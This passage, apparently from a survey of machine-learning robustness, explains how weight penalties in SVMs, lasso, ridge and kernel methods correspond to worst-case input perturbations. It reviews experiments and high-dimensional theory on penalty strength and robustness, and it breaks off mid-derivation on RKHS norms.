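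The second half shows that the adversary can add this much to the loss. Since the data are not separable, every choice of w and b leaves some example with yf(x) ≤ 0. That example's hinge loss is at least 1 and increases linearly as yf(x) falls. The adversary uses its whole budget on that example, which lowers yf(x) by c‖w‖* and raises the loss by the same amount. Only this step uses non-separability. Norms are symmetric, so the adversary can lower a positive example's score as far as it can raise a negative example's.

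The two sides are equal for every w and b, so they have the same minimum. Adding any function of w and b to both sides preserves the equivalence. The penalty is the same whether the adversary must use the whole budget on one example or may divide it freely, and the theorem covers every set of perturbations between these two cases.

Non-separability matters because the hinge loss is zero beyond the margin. If some boundary has every training example on the correct side and more than c away, scaling up the weights gives zero loss under every allowed perturbation. The penalised loss is never zero, because small weights leave some hinge loss and large weights incur the penalty. For separable data the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the two objectives can have different minima.

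### From the unsquared penalty to the standard SVM

The theorem produces c‖w‖₂ for L2 perturbations, while the standard SVM penalises ½‖w‖₂² and multiplies the summed hinge loss by C. Both objectives are convex, so it is enough to match their gradients. If the standard SVM returns nonzero weights w, the same weights minimise the hinge loss plus c‖w‖₂ with

c = ‖w‖₂/C.

For example, an SVM with C = 10 and ‖w‖₂ = 2 corresponds to a total budget of 0.2 for the whole training set. With 1,000 examples, the adversary could move each one by an average of only 0.0002.

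In terms of the averaged penalty, the average budget per example is c/n = 2λ‖w‖₂. It stays bounded as λ grows because the weights shrink. With balanced classes and a very strong penalty, the SVM's weights are (m₊ − m₋)/(4λ), where m₊ and m₋ are the class means, so the average budget is ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ however large λ becomes. An adversary with that budget can move the two classes towards each other until their means coincide.

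### An adversary who may perturb every example

An attacker at test time does not share a budget with other attackers. Each input can move by up to ε, and the corresponding training problem lets the adversary move every training example by up to ε. Minimising the resulting worst-case loss is a form of adversarial training. For a linear model the worst perturbation has an exact formula, and the hinge loss becomes

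max(0, 1 − yf(x) + ε‖w‖*).

The term ε‖w‖* is now inside the maximum. It adds its full value to the loss of an example with yf(x) ≤ 1 and nothing to the loss of one with yf(x) ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖*. Suppose we have w = (3, 4), with an L2 norm of 5, and four examples from a non-separable training set. In one case the whole training set shares a budget of 0.1, and in the other each example has its own budget of 0.1.

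| yf(x) | Hinge loss | Shared budget, all spent on the last example | Separate budget for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The shared budget adds exactly 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Separate budgets add 1.3, less than the 2.0 that a plain penalty with the same total budget of 0.4 would add, because examples with enough margin absorb some or all of the attack.

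Logistic loss behaves similarly, although it has no flat part. If ε‖w‖* = 0.5, the attack adds 0.497 to the loss of an example with yf(x) = −5, but only 0.004 if yf(x) = 5.

The adversarial hinge loss is zero when every training example is on the correct side of the boundary and at least ε + 1/‖w‖* away from it. Larger weights reduce this required distance, so adversarial training favours a boundary far from the training data but does not always favour small weights. A weight penalty grows with the norm even when the boundary is already far from every example.

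Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative because such budgets let the adversary make the worst change to every example at once. If each of the n examples could move by c, the total perturbation could reach nc, and a penalty that covered it would be n times as large. The objection is fair when the perturbations represent measurement noise, which is unlikely to be at its worst everywhere. It is weaker for evasion attacks, where an adversary may well alter every input it submits.

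### Adversarial training in regression

With squared error, the adversary enlarges each residual by ε‖w‖*, and the loss on an example becomes

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)².

Averaging over the training set and expanding the square gives

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖* × (mean absolute residual) + ε²‖w‖*².

The last term is an ordinary squared penalty. The middle term is a norm penalty whose strength depends on how badly the model fits. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* works out how closely the solutions resemble those of ridge regression, the lasso and minimum-norm interpolation, which chooses the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly.

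The resemblance to the lasso and ridge regression is exact under restrictive conditions. Suppose that the features have mean zero, the outputs are nonnegative, and the weights are so small that no prediction exceeds its output. All the residuals are then nonnegative, and their mean equals the mean output because the predictions average zero. This makes the middle term a fixed multiple of ‖w‖*, so the objective is the mean squared error plus an increasing function of that norm. L∞ attacks then give a lasso solution for some λ, and L2 attacks give a ridge solution. These conditions suit a model without an offset whose outputs lie well above zero, which is an unusual way to fit a regression. The paper also derives an approximate version for features distributed symmetrically around zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, varying λ in the lasso and ε in L∞ adversarial training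 moved the coefficients along almost the same paths.

The methods differ when there are more features than training examples. If the training inputs are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator is the exact solution of adversarial training for every positive ε up to a threshold, and for no ε above it. Ridge regression reaches the interpolator only in the limit λ → 0. One training example shows why. Let y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1, and write the weights as w = ax. Adversarial training minimises

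|1 − a| + ε|a|

or, equivalently, its square. For a between 0 and 1, this expression has slope ε − 1. The minimum is at a = 1 whenever ε < 1, and it jumps to a = 0 when ε exceeds 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks smoothly. At ε = 0.5, adversarial training still fits the example exactly, while ridge regression with λ = 0.5 predicts 0.67.

Training against a small perturbation can thus leave the solution unchanged, because the minimum-norm interpolator is already optimal on the training data against any attack below the threshold. With larger training sets, the weights also become zero once ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the numerator uses the same norm that measures the attack.

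The dependence on residuals makes ε easier to choose than the lasso's λ. To guarantee a given prediction error, the lasso needs a λ proportional to the standard deviation of the output noise, which is usually unknown. For L∞ adversarial training, the paper obtains a guarantee of the same order with an ε that does not depend on the noise. Noisier outputs produce larger residuals, which strengthen the penalty through the middle term. The square-root lasso, which minimises an unsquared error plus an L1 penalty, has the same property.

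### When the two problems coincide

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, asked when, in general, a worst-case regression problem reduces to a loss plus a penalty. For any norm of the residuals and any norm penalty on the weights, they construct a set of perturbations that makes the two problems equal, but that set may not describe a plausible adversary. For the sets that researchers would naturally choose, whether the problems are equal depends on the loss as well as on the perturbations.

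| What the adversary may change | Loss | Penalty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix X, with Frobenius norm up to ρ | ‖r‖₂ | ρ‖w‖₂ |
| Each column of X, with L2 norm up to c | ‖r‖₂ | c‖w‖₁ |
| Each row of X, by up to ε | Sum of absolute residuals | nε‖w‖* |
| Each row of X, by up to ε | ‖r‖₂ | None that is exact |

Each row is one training example, so the last two lines describe an adversary with a separate budget for each example. Absolute error rises at the same rate wherever the residual starts, and every example adds the same amount to the loss. Squared error rises faster for large residuals, which ties the cost of the attack to the fit. (The last line uses the norm ‖r‖₂, but it has the same minimisers as the adversarial squared error above.)

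The gap can be large. If the adversary can change every entry of X by up to ε, the worst-case value of ‖r‖₂ lies between ‖r‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ and ‖r‖₂ + √n ε‖w‖₁. It is close to the lower bound when one residual is much larger than the others, and reaches the upper bound when all the residuals are the same size. With 10,000 examples, the penalties in the two bounds differ by a factor of 100. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also prove that when the penalised and adversarial problems are not equivalent, they may have no solution in common, whatever the value of λ.

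### Matching the penalty to the attack

When an equivalence holds, it identifies the perturbations that a penalty guards against. The dual-norm rule pairs an L1 penalty with L∞ perturbations, for example. Using the wrong penalty can leave a model vulnerable. Suppose a single training example has output 1, one feature equal to 1 and 100 features equal to 0.1. Many weight vectors fit it exactly. The one with the smallest L2 norm puts 0.5 on the large feature and 0.05 on each small one, while the one with the smallest L1 norm puts 1 on the large feature and 0 on the rest.

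| Weights | L2 norm | L1 norm | L2 decision distance | L∞ decision distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 norm | 0.71 | 5.5 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Smallest L1 norm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Spreading the weights increases the distance by about 40% against an L2 adversary but reduces it by more than 80% against an L∞ adversary, who can alter all 101 features at once. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* gives a general version of this problem. The paper's bound on the additional error from L∞ attacks on the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of features.

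Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that the lasso is also equivalent to training against column perturbations. Their adversary can change the column of values for feature j by an L2 distance of up to cⱼ, independently of the other features. The proof has the same two steps as before. The triangle inequality limits the increase in error to Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|, and the adversary reaches this limit by shifting every column along the residual vector. The squared and unsquared forms of the lasso again have the same solutions at different penalty strengths.

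This interpretation also explains why the lasso sets some weights to zero. When the residuals are not all zero, a feature has zero weight in the solution only if a change within its budget could make it uncorrelated with the residuals. The features the model drops are those whose apparent usefulness the adversary could erase. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) repeats this explanation and states the equivalence for uncorrelated features of equal length, but the proof by Xu and colleagues does not need that condition.

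In their work on SVMs, Xu and colleagues suggest choosing the norm from the data. One can split the training set in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and see in which directions the two differ. They also observe that rescaling features to equal variance amounts to assuming larger disturbances in features that vary more. This assumption suits natural variation better than the adversaries in the earlier rescaling examples, whose budgets were set in the original units.

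A norm ball can also contain inputs that could never occur. In *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026) address data that must be positive, such as prices or power demand. A large enough box or ellipsoid around a positive value includes negative ones, and protecting against these can make the solution needlessly cautious or leave the problem with no solution. Their set instead puts a budget on t − ln t − 1, where t is the ratio of the altered value to the original. This quantity grows without limit as t approaches zero, so the altered value stays positive at any budget. They tested the set on SVMs, among other problems. The worst case over this set is still computable, but it is no longer a norm of the weights.

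### Perturbing the distribution

A further version of the equivalence lets the adversary alter the distribution of the training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which probability must be moved to turn one into the other. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. They show that if the adversary cannot change labels, familiar regularised methods emerge as special cases. The limit on the Wasserstein distance determines the strength of the penalty, and the distance used for the inputs determines its norm.

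For the hinge loss and a radius ρ, the penalty is ρ‖w‖*. This resembles the shared budget with c = nρ, except that the adversary can also split an example and move only part of its probability. Suppose there is a single example with yf(x) = 3, and that ‖w‖* = 5 and ρ = 0.1. Moving the whole example by 0.1 reduces yf(x) to 2.5, so the hinge loss remains zero. Moving 1% of its probability by 10 gives that part a loss of 48, which adds 0.48 to the average. Moving 0.1% by 100 adds 0.498. As the share shrinks, the increase approaches the full penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

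The flat part of the hinge loss therefore offers no protection, and the penalty is correct even for separable data. But the worst case requires moving a tiny share of the inputs enormous distances. If inputs have natural limits, as pixel values do, such moves are impossible and the penalty may overstate the worst case. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the distributional problem matches the classical one, in which the adversary moves whole examples, only under a condition on how the data are spread (for regression) or on their separability (for classification).

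They also use the distributional form to bound the expected loss on new data, which cannot exceed the worst-case loss if the set of distributions is large enough to contain the true one. The required radius shrinks very slowly in high dimensions, roughly as n^(−1/(d+1)) for n examples with d features. For images of 784 pixels, halving the radius would take 2⁷⁸⁵ times as much data. By limiting the size of the weights, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain a bound that improves with the square root of n regardless of dimension. Both bounds apply to test inputs that no adversary has altered.

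### From training loss to new inputs

The SVM theorem does imply a guarantee about decisions on the training set. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the total worst-case loss limits the number of mistakes. Setting c = nε covers an adversary who can move every example by ε, and the share of training examples that it can get misclassified is at most

mean hinge loss + ε‖w‖*.

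With a mean hinge loss of 0.2, a norm of 2 and ε = 0.1, that share is at most 40%. The bound also holds for separable data, since it needs only the first half of the proof. It can be very loose, and ordinary training does not minimise it for the relevant budget. For example, the SVM with C = 10 and 1,000 examples had an average budget of 0.0002, 500 times smaller than 0.1.

The theorem also does not guarantee that any particular example is robust. In that SVM, with ‖w‖₂ = 2 and a shared budget of 0.2, a training example with a score of 0.3 is 0.15 from the boundary, so the adversary can flip its classification without using the whole budget. The penalty adds 0.4 to the total loss over 1,000 examples whether or not the adversary can flip any of them.

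Xu and colleagues use their theorem to prove that regularised SVMs generalise to new inputs. The proof pairs test examples with training examples of the same class at most a fixed distance away. As the samples grow, almost every test example has such a partner, and the loss on the test set is then close to a worst-case loss on the training set. But this argument uses the whole perturbation budget to cover the natural difference between the two samples, so it gives no guarantee against an adversary who then moves the test example further.

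The relation between training and test budgets also depends on the data. In the earlier example with two normally distributed classes, the ridge penalty that maximises robust accuracy is known for each test budget. The formula ρ = λ‖w‖₂/‖r‖₂, adapted to an averaged loss, converts that penalty into a root-mean-square perturbation of the training inputs. The last row uses the variant in which the second feature was precise and had a larger mean.

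| Class mean and variances | L2 budget at test time | Best λ | Equivalent training perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), variances 1 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0.1), variances 1 and 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.1), variances 1 and 0.01 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.46 |
| (1, 0.5), variances 4 and 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.13 |

The training perturbation is always smaller than the test budget, by a tenth to more than half. Even for the same test budget of 0.30, the best λ differs between the two problems by a factor of about 27. Adversarial training also requires tuning the budget. In the experiments in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, the training budget that gave the lowest error under attack did not always match the attacker's.

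## How penalty strength affects robustness in experiments and high-dimensional theory

The equivalence theorems show which training perturbations a penalty guards against, but not how many test inputs it will protect. Researchers have studied this by training the same model with weak and strong penalties and attacking both versions. For some simple data distributions, they can also calculate the error under attack exactly, even when there are about as many features as training examples.

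### Weak and strong penalties on digits and malware

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trained several kinds of classifier, each at two penalty strengths. They chose strengths that would give both versions similar accuracy on unaltered data, and attacked each version with full knowledge of the model.

One task was to separate 8s from 9s in MNIST, with 5,900 training images and 1,000 test images in each of ten random splits. The attacks used perturbations with a bounded L2 norm. A perturbation of norm 1, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 3.6% of its range.

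The other task was to detect malware in DREBIN, a collection of about 125,000 Android apps. Each app is represented by a list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, and Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features. Their attacker disguised malicious apps as legitimate ones by adding features, but could not remove any, since removal might break the malware. They capped the number of features the attacker could add, which is an L1 limit. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps.

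Each table cell gives the result for the weaker penalty, then the stronger one. The MNIST columns show the share of test images misclassified, and the DREBIN columns show the share of malicious apps missed. The ridge classifier's α multiplies the penalty, so a larger α means stronger regularisation.

| Model | Setting | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, L2 budget 1 | DREBIN, no attack | DREBIN, 5 added features |
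|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100, 0.01 | 3%, 2% | 96%, 19% | 13%, 12% | 98%, 27% |
| Logistic regression | C = 10, 1 | 2%, 2% | 89%, 60% | 7%, 7% | 84%, 57% |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1, 10 | 3%, 3% | 100%, 83% | 8%, 8% | 99%, 34% |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | C = 100, 1 | 1%, 1% | 17%, 10% | 5%, 8% | 49%, 17% |

The stronger penalty reduced the error under attack in every case. The effect was largest for the linear SVM, but its two values of C differ by a factor of 10,000, while those for logistic regression differ by a factor of 10. The table therefore cannot show which method benefits most from regularisation. With only two settings per method, it also cannot show where the benefit peaks or how much a still stronger penalty would reduce accuracy.

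The protection disappeared at larger budgets. On MNIST, doubling the budget from 1 to 2 raised the strongly penalised linear SVM's error from 19% to 79%, and at a budget of 5 every model in the table misclassified every image. On DREBIN, the same SVM missed 56% of malicious apps after 10 features were added and 95% after 30.

For most of these models, the stronger penalty did not visibly worsen performance on unaltered data. The exception was the Gaussian-kernel SVM on DREBIN, which missed 8% of unaltered malware instead of 5%. However, its miss rate on malware with five added features fell by 32 percentage points. Whether the stronger penalty is worthwhile there depends on how often attackers adapt their apps to the detector.

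Both Gaussian-kernel SVMs used γ = 0.01. If γ multiplies the squared distance, as in most SVM software, the lengthscale is 7.1, so the MNIST budget of 1 was about a seventh of a lengthscale. Keeping γ fixed isolates the effect of the penalty, but the experiment does not test whether a longer lengthscale would have helped.

To make their attacks on kernel machines more reliable, Demontis and colleagues started each search from two points, the original input and a point moved towards a random example of the other class. They also tested perturbations designed for other models, which could have revealed weaknesses that the direct attack missed. None of these perturbations did more damage to either Gaussian-kernel SVM than the direct attack at any budget they reported. This makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the results, although all the attacks used gradients and could have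 missed the same perturbations.

Demontis and colleagues also tested face recognition on images from Labeled Faces in the Wild, but only against poisoning. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the linear SVM's error was 27% under the weaker penalty and 19% under the stronger one. Without poisoning, the error was higher under the stronger penalty, at 17% compared with 14%.

### What the size of the gradient explains

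Demontis and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller input gradients. They measured gradient size as the dual norm of the gradient of the attacker's loss, averaged over the test inputs. This loss was −yf(x), so for a linear model the measure equals the dual norm of w, which is the most the output can change per unit of budget. Within each method, the strongly penalised version had smaller gradients and a lower error under attack.

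Smaller gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because rescaling a linear classifier can shrink them without changing any decision. The penalty must also have moved the boundary, probably by reducing the kind of tilt that Tanay and Griffin measured. Gradient size also does not fully explain the differences between methods. Weakly penalised logistic regression had the largest gradients on MNIST, but the weakly penalised linear SVM and ridge classifier made more errors at a budget of 1. Demontis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing gradient sizes between different learning algorithms.

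### Sparse and dense attacks

The sparse DREBIN attack changes only a few features, but it can change each of them completely. The dual norm for an L1 budget is the largest absolute weight, so a classifier resists such attacks best when it spreads its weight over many features.

Suppose a detector gives a malicious app a score of 1.05 and labels anything below zero legitimate. If a single absent feature has a weight of −2, adding it evades detection. If 20 absent features have a weight of −0.1 each, the attacker must add 11 of them. Both sets of weights have an L1 norm of 2, so an L1 penalty treats them equally. Their L2 norms are 2 and 0.45, so an L2 penalty is smaller for the spread-out weights.

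A dense attack that changes every feature by up to ε lowers the score by 2ε in either case. An L1 penalty limits this change directly, but it tends to concentrate the weights on few features, which can make a sparse attack easier. The linear models in the table used L2 penalties, which give some protection against sparse attacks because no single weight can exceed the L2 norm of the weights, though other penalties suit these attacks better.

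### Fitting the data exactly without noise

When a linear model has more features than training examples, ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as λ approaches zero, and so fits the training data exactly in the limit. Much theoretical work had suggested that a penalty is nearly useless for ordinary prediction in this setting. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved that the penalty can still reduce the error under attack, even if the training outputs contain no errors.

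They assume that the features are independent standard normal variables and that each output is exactly w*·x, where the true weights w* have length 1. The number of features d and the number of examples n both grow, with their ratio γ = d/n fixed (this γ is not the kernel parameter). The adversary may move an input by an L2 distance of at most ε, and only at right angles to w*, so the correct output never changes.

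This restriction leads to a short formula. Let R be the ordinary mean squared error, and let P be the squared length of the part of the learned weights that is perpendicular to w*. The adversary can exploit only that part, so it adds ε√P to each absolute error. The errors are normally distributed with variance R, and their mean absolute value is therefore √(2R/π). Squaring the enlarged error and averaging gives

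error under attack = R + ε²P + ε√(8PR/π).

Donhauser and colleagues also give exact limits for R and P at any λ. At ε = 0.4, the budget used in their graphs, the limits have the following values. The penalties in the second and fourth rows are close to the best for their ratios.

| Features per example | λ | Weight along w* | Weight perpendicular to w* | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
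| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 with or without an attack. Under attack with five features per example, the exact fit therefore does worse than predicting zero, and the fit with the best penalty does only slightly better.

The perpendicular weight arises because there are too few examples to determine w*. The exact fit is the projection of w* onto the directions that the training inputs span. With five features per example, this projection keeps a fifth of the squared length of w*, and most of that is perpendicular to w*. Increasing λ shrinks both parts of the learned weights. Shrinking the part along w* raises the ordinary error, but the perpendicular part matters more under attack, so some shrinkage lowers the error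 under attack.

The gain comes entirely from lower output sensitivity. In the table, the penalty slightly increases the angle between the learned and true weights, from 45.0 to 45.5 degrees with two features per example and from 63.4 to 64.5 degrees with five. A classifier that used only the sign of the score would therefore become slightly less robust, so this regression result does not by itself support using a penalty in classification.

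### Exact fitting in classification

For classification, Donhauser and colleagues find a different reason to use a penalty. They train logistic regression with a ridge penalty against L∞ perturbations, on data where the true class depends only on the sign of one feature. In their simulations with 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and a perturbation budget of 0.1, the model classified every perturbed training example correctly once the penalty strength λ was small enough. Reducing λ well past that point raised test error both with and without an attack, so the right penalty improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

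As λ approaches zero, the direction of the weights approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin over the perturbed training set. With so many features, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a weight that helps with one example does little for the others. Maximising the smallest margin therefore puts small weights on many irrelevant features, and an L∞ adversary can perturb all of them at once.

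A strong penalty keeps the scores small, so, as in Tanay and Griffin's analysis, the model maximises an average over the training examples instead of protecting the worst one. If μⱼ is the average of y times feature j over the training set, the best weight on that feature is proportional to

sign(μⱼ) max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0).

μⱼ is about 0.80 for the relevant feature, while for an irrelevant feature it is random with a standard deviation of 0.032. A budget of 0.1 therefore sets all but about a dozen of the 7,999 irrelevant weights to zero. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture this preference for sparse weights and support it with simulations. The explanation relies on the true classifier also being sparse.

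They also considered whether adversarial training had itself introduced label noise. A perturbation of 0.1 pushes about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, which makes their labels wrong. But when they allowed only perturbations that left the true score unchanged, the best positive λ still beat the exact fit.

### Fitting noise exactly

Real training data usually contain noise, and fitting it exactly can harm robustness much more. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear regression on data for which an exact fit predicts well on ordinary inputs. The data have a few directions of high variance and very many of low variance, which absorb the noise without much effect on ordinary predictions. Hao and Zhang prove that as the training set grows, the ordinary error of the exact fit can approach zero while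 its error under an L2 attack grows without limit.

A rough calculation shows how. Suppose one feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 100,000 minor features each have variance 0.00001 and a true weight of zero. The training set has 1,000 examples, and the noise in the outputs has variance 0.1. In each example, the squares of the minor features sum to about 1, and the vectors of minor features for different examples are nearly perpendicular. Fitting the noise with the minor features therefore requires weights whose squares sum to about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100.

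On ordinary inputs, these weights add only 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001 to the mean squared error. But the weight vector now has a length of about 10, so an adversary with an L2 budget of 0.1 can change the prediction by about 1. The same perturbation could change the true function's output by at most 0.1.

A ridge penalty works well in this example. With an averaged λ of 0.009, the minor weights shrink to about a tenth of their size, while the weight on the main feature falls by only 1%. The adversary can then change the prediction by about 0.14, and the ordinary error falls too. This works only because the true function does not use the minor features. If the true weights are spread over many directions whose variances decline slowly, shrinking the noise also removes much of the signal. Hao and Zhang prove that under conditions like these, no value of λ keeps both the ordinary error and the error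 under attack small.

They also point out that without noise, the exact fit is a projection of the true weights, so its L2 norm cannot exceed theirs. An L2 adversary therefore cannot change the exact fit's output by more than it could change the true function's. This limits the harm in the noiseless regression of Donhauser and colleagues, although the exact fit is still not the best choice under attack.

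### Exact fits beyond linear models

Kernel ridge regression with λ = 0 can also fit the training data exactly. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove a result for all methods that fit the data exactly, whatever their kernel or architecture. They assume that the true function is smooth, that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a cube of fixed dimension d, and that the outputs have normally distributed noise.

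An adversary can move a test input onto any training example within its reach. A model that fits the training data exactly must reproduce that example's noise, however well it predicts elsewhere. With n training examples in d dimensions and a perturbation radius r, the number of examples within reach is proportional to nrᵈ. When this number is small, the noise adds an error of order nrᵈ. Once this number exceeds a constant, the error no longer approaches zero as n grows, and when many examples are within reach, the error increases with the logarithm of their number.

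More data can therefore make an exact fit less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. The best methods that do not fit exactly avoid this by averaging out the noise. A model can still take some account of individual examples and match the best possible rate, but only if its allowed error on the training set grows in proportion to √(log n), as the largest of n normal noise values does.

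Peng and Yang tested several methods on a cubic function of one variable, with 80 training examples between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. At a perturbation radius of 0.05, about two training examples lie within that distance of a typical test input.

| Method | Fit to the training data | Error without attack | Error at radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | Smooths out the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
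| The same, altered only at the training inputs | Within 0.3 of every output | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a kernel that is infinite at zero | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |

The altered version in the second row differs from the original only at isolated points. Ordinary test inputs almost never land on those points, so the alteration doesn't change the error without an attack, but an adversary can reach them easily. The altered function is discontinuous, but Peng and Yang prove that continuous functions with very narrow spikes behave the same way.

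How much this matters for images is less clear. The critical radius is of order n^(−1/d), which for 60,000 images of 784 pixels is 0.986, nearly the whole range of a pixel. Training examples are so far apart in high dimensions that a small perturbation seldom reaches any of them. Peng and Yang accordingly find that more dimensions can make an exact fit safer. The mechanism Hao and Zhang describe does not require the adversary to reach a training example, so it is the more plausible threat in high dimensions.

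Fitting noisy labels can also do less harm in classification than in regression, because a classifier can get every label right without matching an exact value. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error, with and without an attack. The result requires moderate perturbations and data from two well-behaved clusters.

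### Adding more features

In ordinary linear regression, the number of weights equals the number of input features, so one cannot add weights without changing the data. Random-feature regression allows the number of weights to be chosen independently. It computes N fixed nonlinear features of the input, each with randomly chosen coefficients, and learns only the weights that combine them. Rahimi and Recht introduced this method as a fast approximation to kernel methods.

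In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derive the exact error of an adversarially trained random features model under L2 attacks. They assume standard normal inputs and outputs that are a linear function of the input plus noise, with a true weight vector of length 1. The numbers of examples n, input dimensions d and random features N all grow in proportion.

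With almost no perturbation, the error peaks when the number of features N equals the number of training examples n and then falls, and the best model has infinitely many features. With a larger perturbation budget of up to 0.5, three examples per input dimension and no noise, the best number of features is finite, though still larger than n. At budgets of 1 or more, the error first rises with N and later falls, but never below its starting value of 1 plus the noise variance. A model that always predicts zero has the same error, so adversarial training at these budgets does no better than ignoring the input.

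With more data, extra features increase the error even at small budgets. One graph shows this over its whole range of feature counts, at a budget of 0.1 and 100 examples per input dimension. Gradient descent on a problem with 100 dimensions and 300 examples closely matched the theory.

The true function in this work is linear, so nonlinear features add little to a simpler model, and Yadav and colleagues' random-feature experiments raise doubts about how far the conclusion extends in practice. Theoretical results for classification are also more mixed. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a model in which hidden variables determine the class and the classifier sees only noisy features derived from them. There may be more or fewer features than hidden variables, and both numbers grow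 in proportion to the number of training examples. They find that more features can reduce the overall error under attack while increasing the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before an attack but wrongly after it. Some of these trends reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large.

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a successful attack. Like Donhauser and colleagues, they distinguish perturbations that preserve the true score from those that may change it. For an L2 budget and a linear classifier without an offset, a perturbation that preserves the true score can flip the prediction when

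ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|,

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to the true weights. If the features are independent with variance 1, the learned weights are 45 degrees from the true ones and the budget is 1, such an attack exists for 52% of inputs. An unrestricted attacker can flip 68%. The unrestricted figure stays the same even for a perfect classifier, because it includes inputs that really do change class. The restricted figure falls to zero as the angle closes, so it is a better measure of what a penalty or more data could fix.

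### Choosing the norm when data are scarce

Most of this theory varies the strength of an L2 penalty. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, instead ask which norm to penalise. They analyse linear classifiers trained adversarially on data with independent normal features and labels from a true linear rule, possibly with noise. The numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio.

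They split the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until the adversary moves them. Without label noise, the ordinary error is the angle between the learned and true weights divided by 180 degrees. For an L∞ attack, the boundary error depends on that angle and on

t = ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂,

the largest change in score relative to the score's standard deviation. At an angle of 45 degrees, their formula for the total error under attack simplifies to Φ(t)², where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

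Suppose two classifiers with 784 features each have a weight vector 45 degrees from the true one, so that each misclassifies 25% of unaltered inputs. One has normally distributed weights on all the features, while the other has weights of equal size on a tenth of them and zero on the rest. At an L∞ budget of 0.018, t is 0.40 for the dense classifier and 0.16 for the sparse one, and their error rates under attack are 43% and 32%. An L1 penalty favours the sparse classifier, but it helps overall only if sparsity does not increase the angle too much.

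Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties under L∞ attacks, choosing the best λ for each. The L1 penalty beat the L2 penalty when examples were few relative to features and the attack budget was large. With very little data, the L1 penalty did better because its boundary error approached zero, while that of the other penalties did not. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the calculations.

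Without an attack, they expected the L2 penalty to do best on these normally distributed data, so using an L1 penalty against a weak adversary can reduce accuracy for little protection. They also tried penalties of the form Σ|wⱼ|ʳ with as many examples as features. As the attack budget grew, the best exponent r fell smoothly from 2 to 1, and at intermediate budgets an exponent between 1 and 2 gave a lower error under attack than either the L1 or the L2 penalty.

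## Why kernel functions with a small norm change slowly

In a linear model, the dual norm of the weights gives the largest change in score per unit of perturbation. The RKHS norm similarly bounds the change in a kernel method's score per unit of kernel distance. The protection a small norm gives therefore depends on how fast the kernel distance grows as an adversary moves an input.

### The norm-times-distance bound

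A reproducing kernel Hilbert space gets its name from the property that the value of any of its functions at x is an inner product,

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩,

where k(·, x) is the function that compares every input with x, and also serves as the feature vector of x. Subtracting the same expression for x′ gives

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩.

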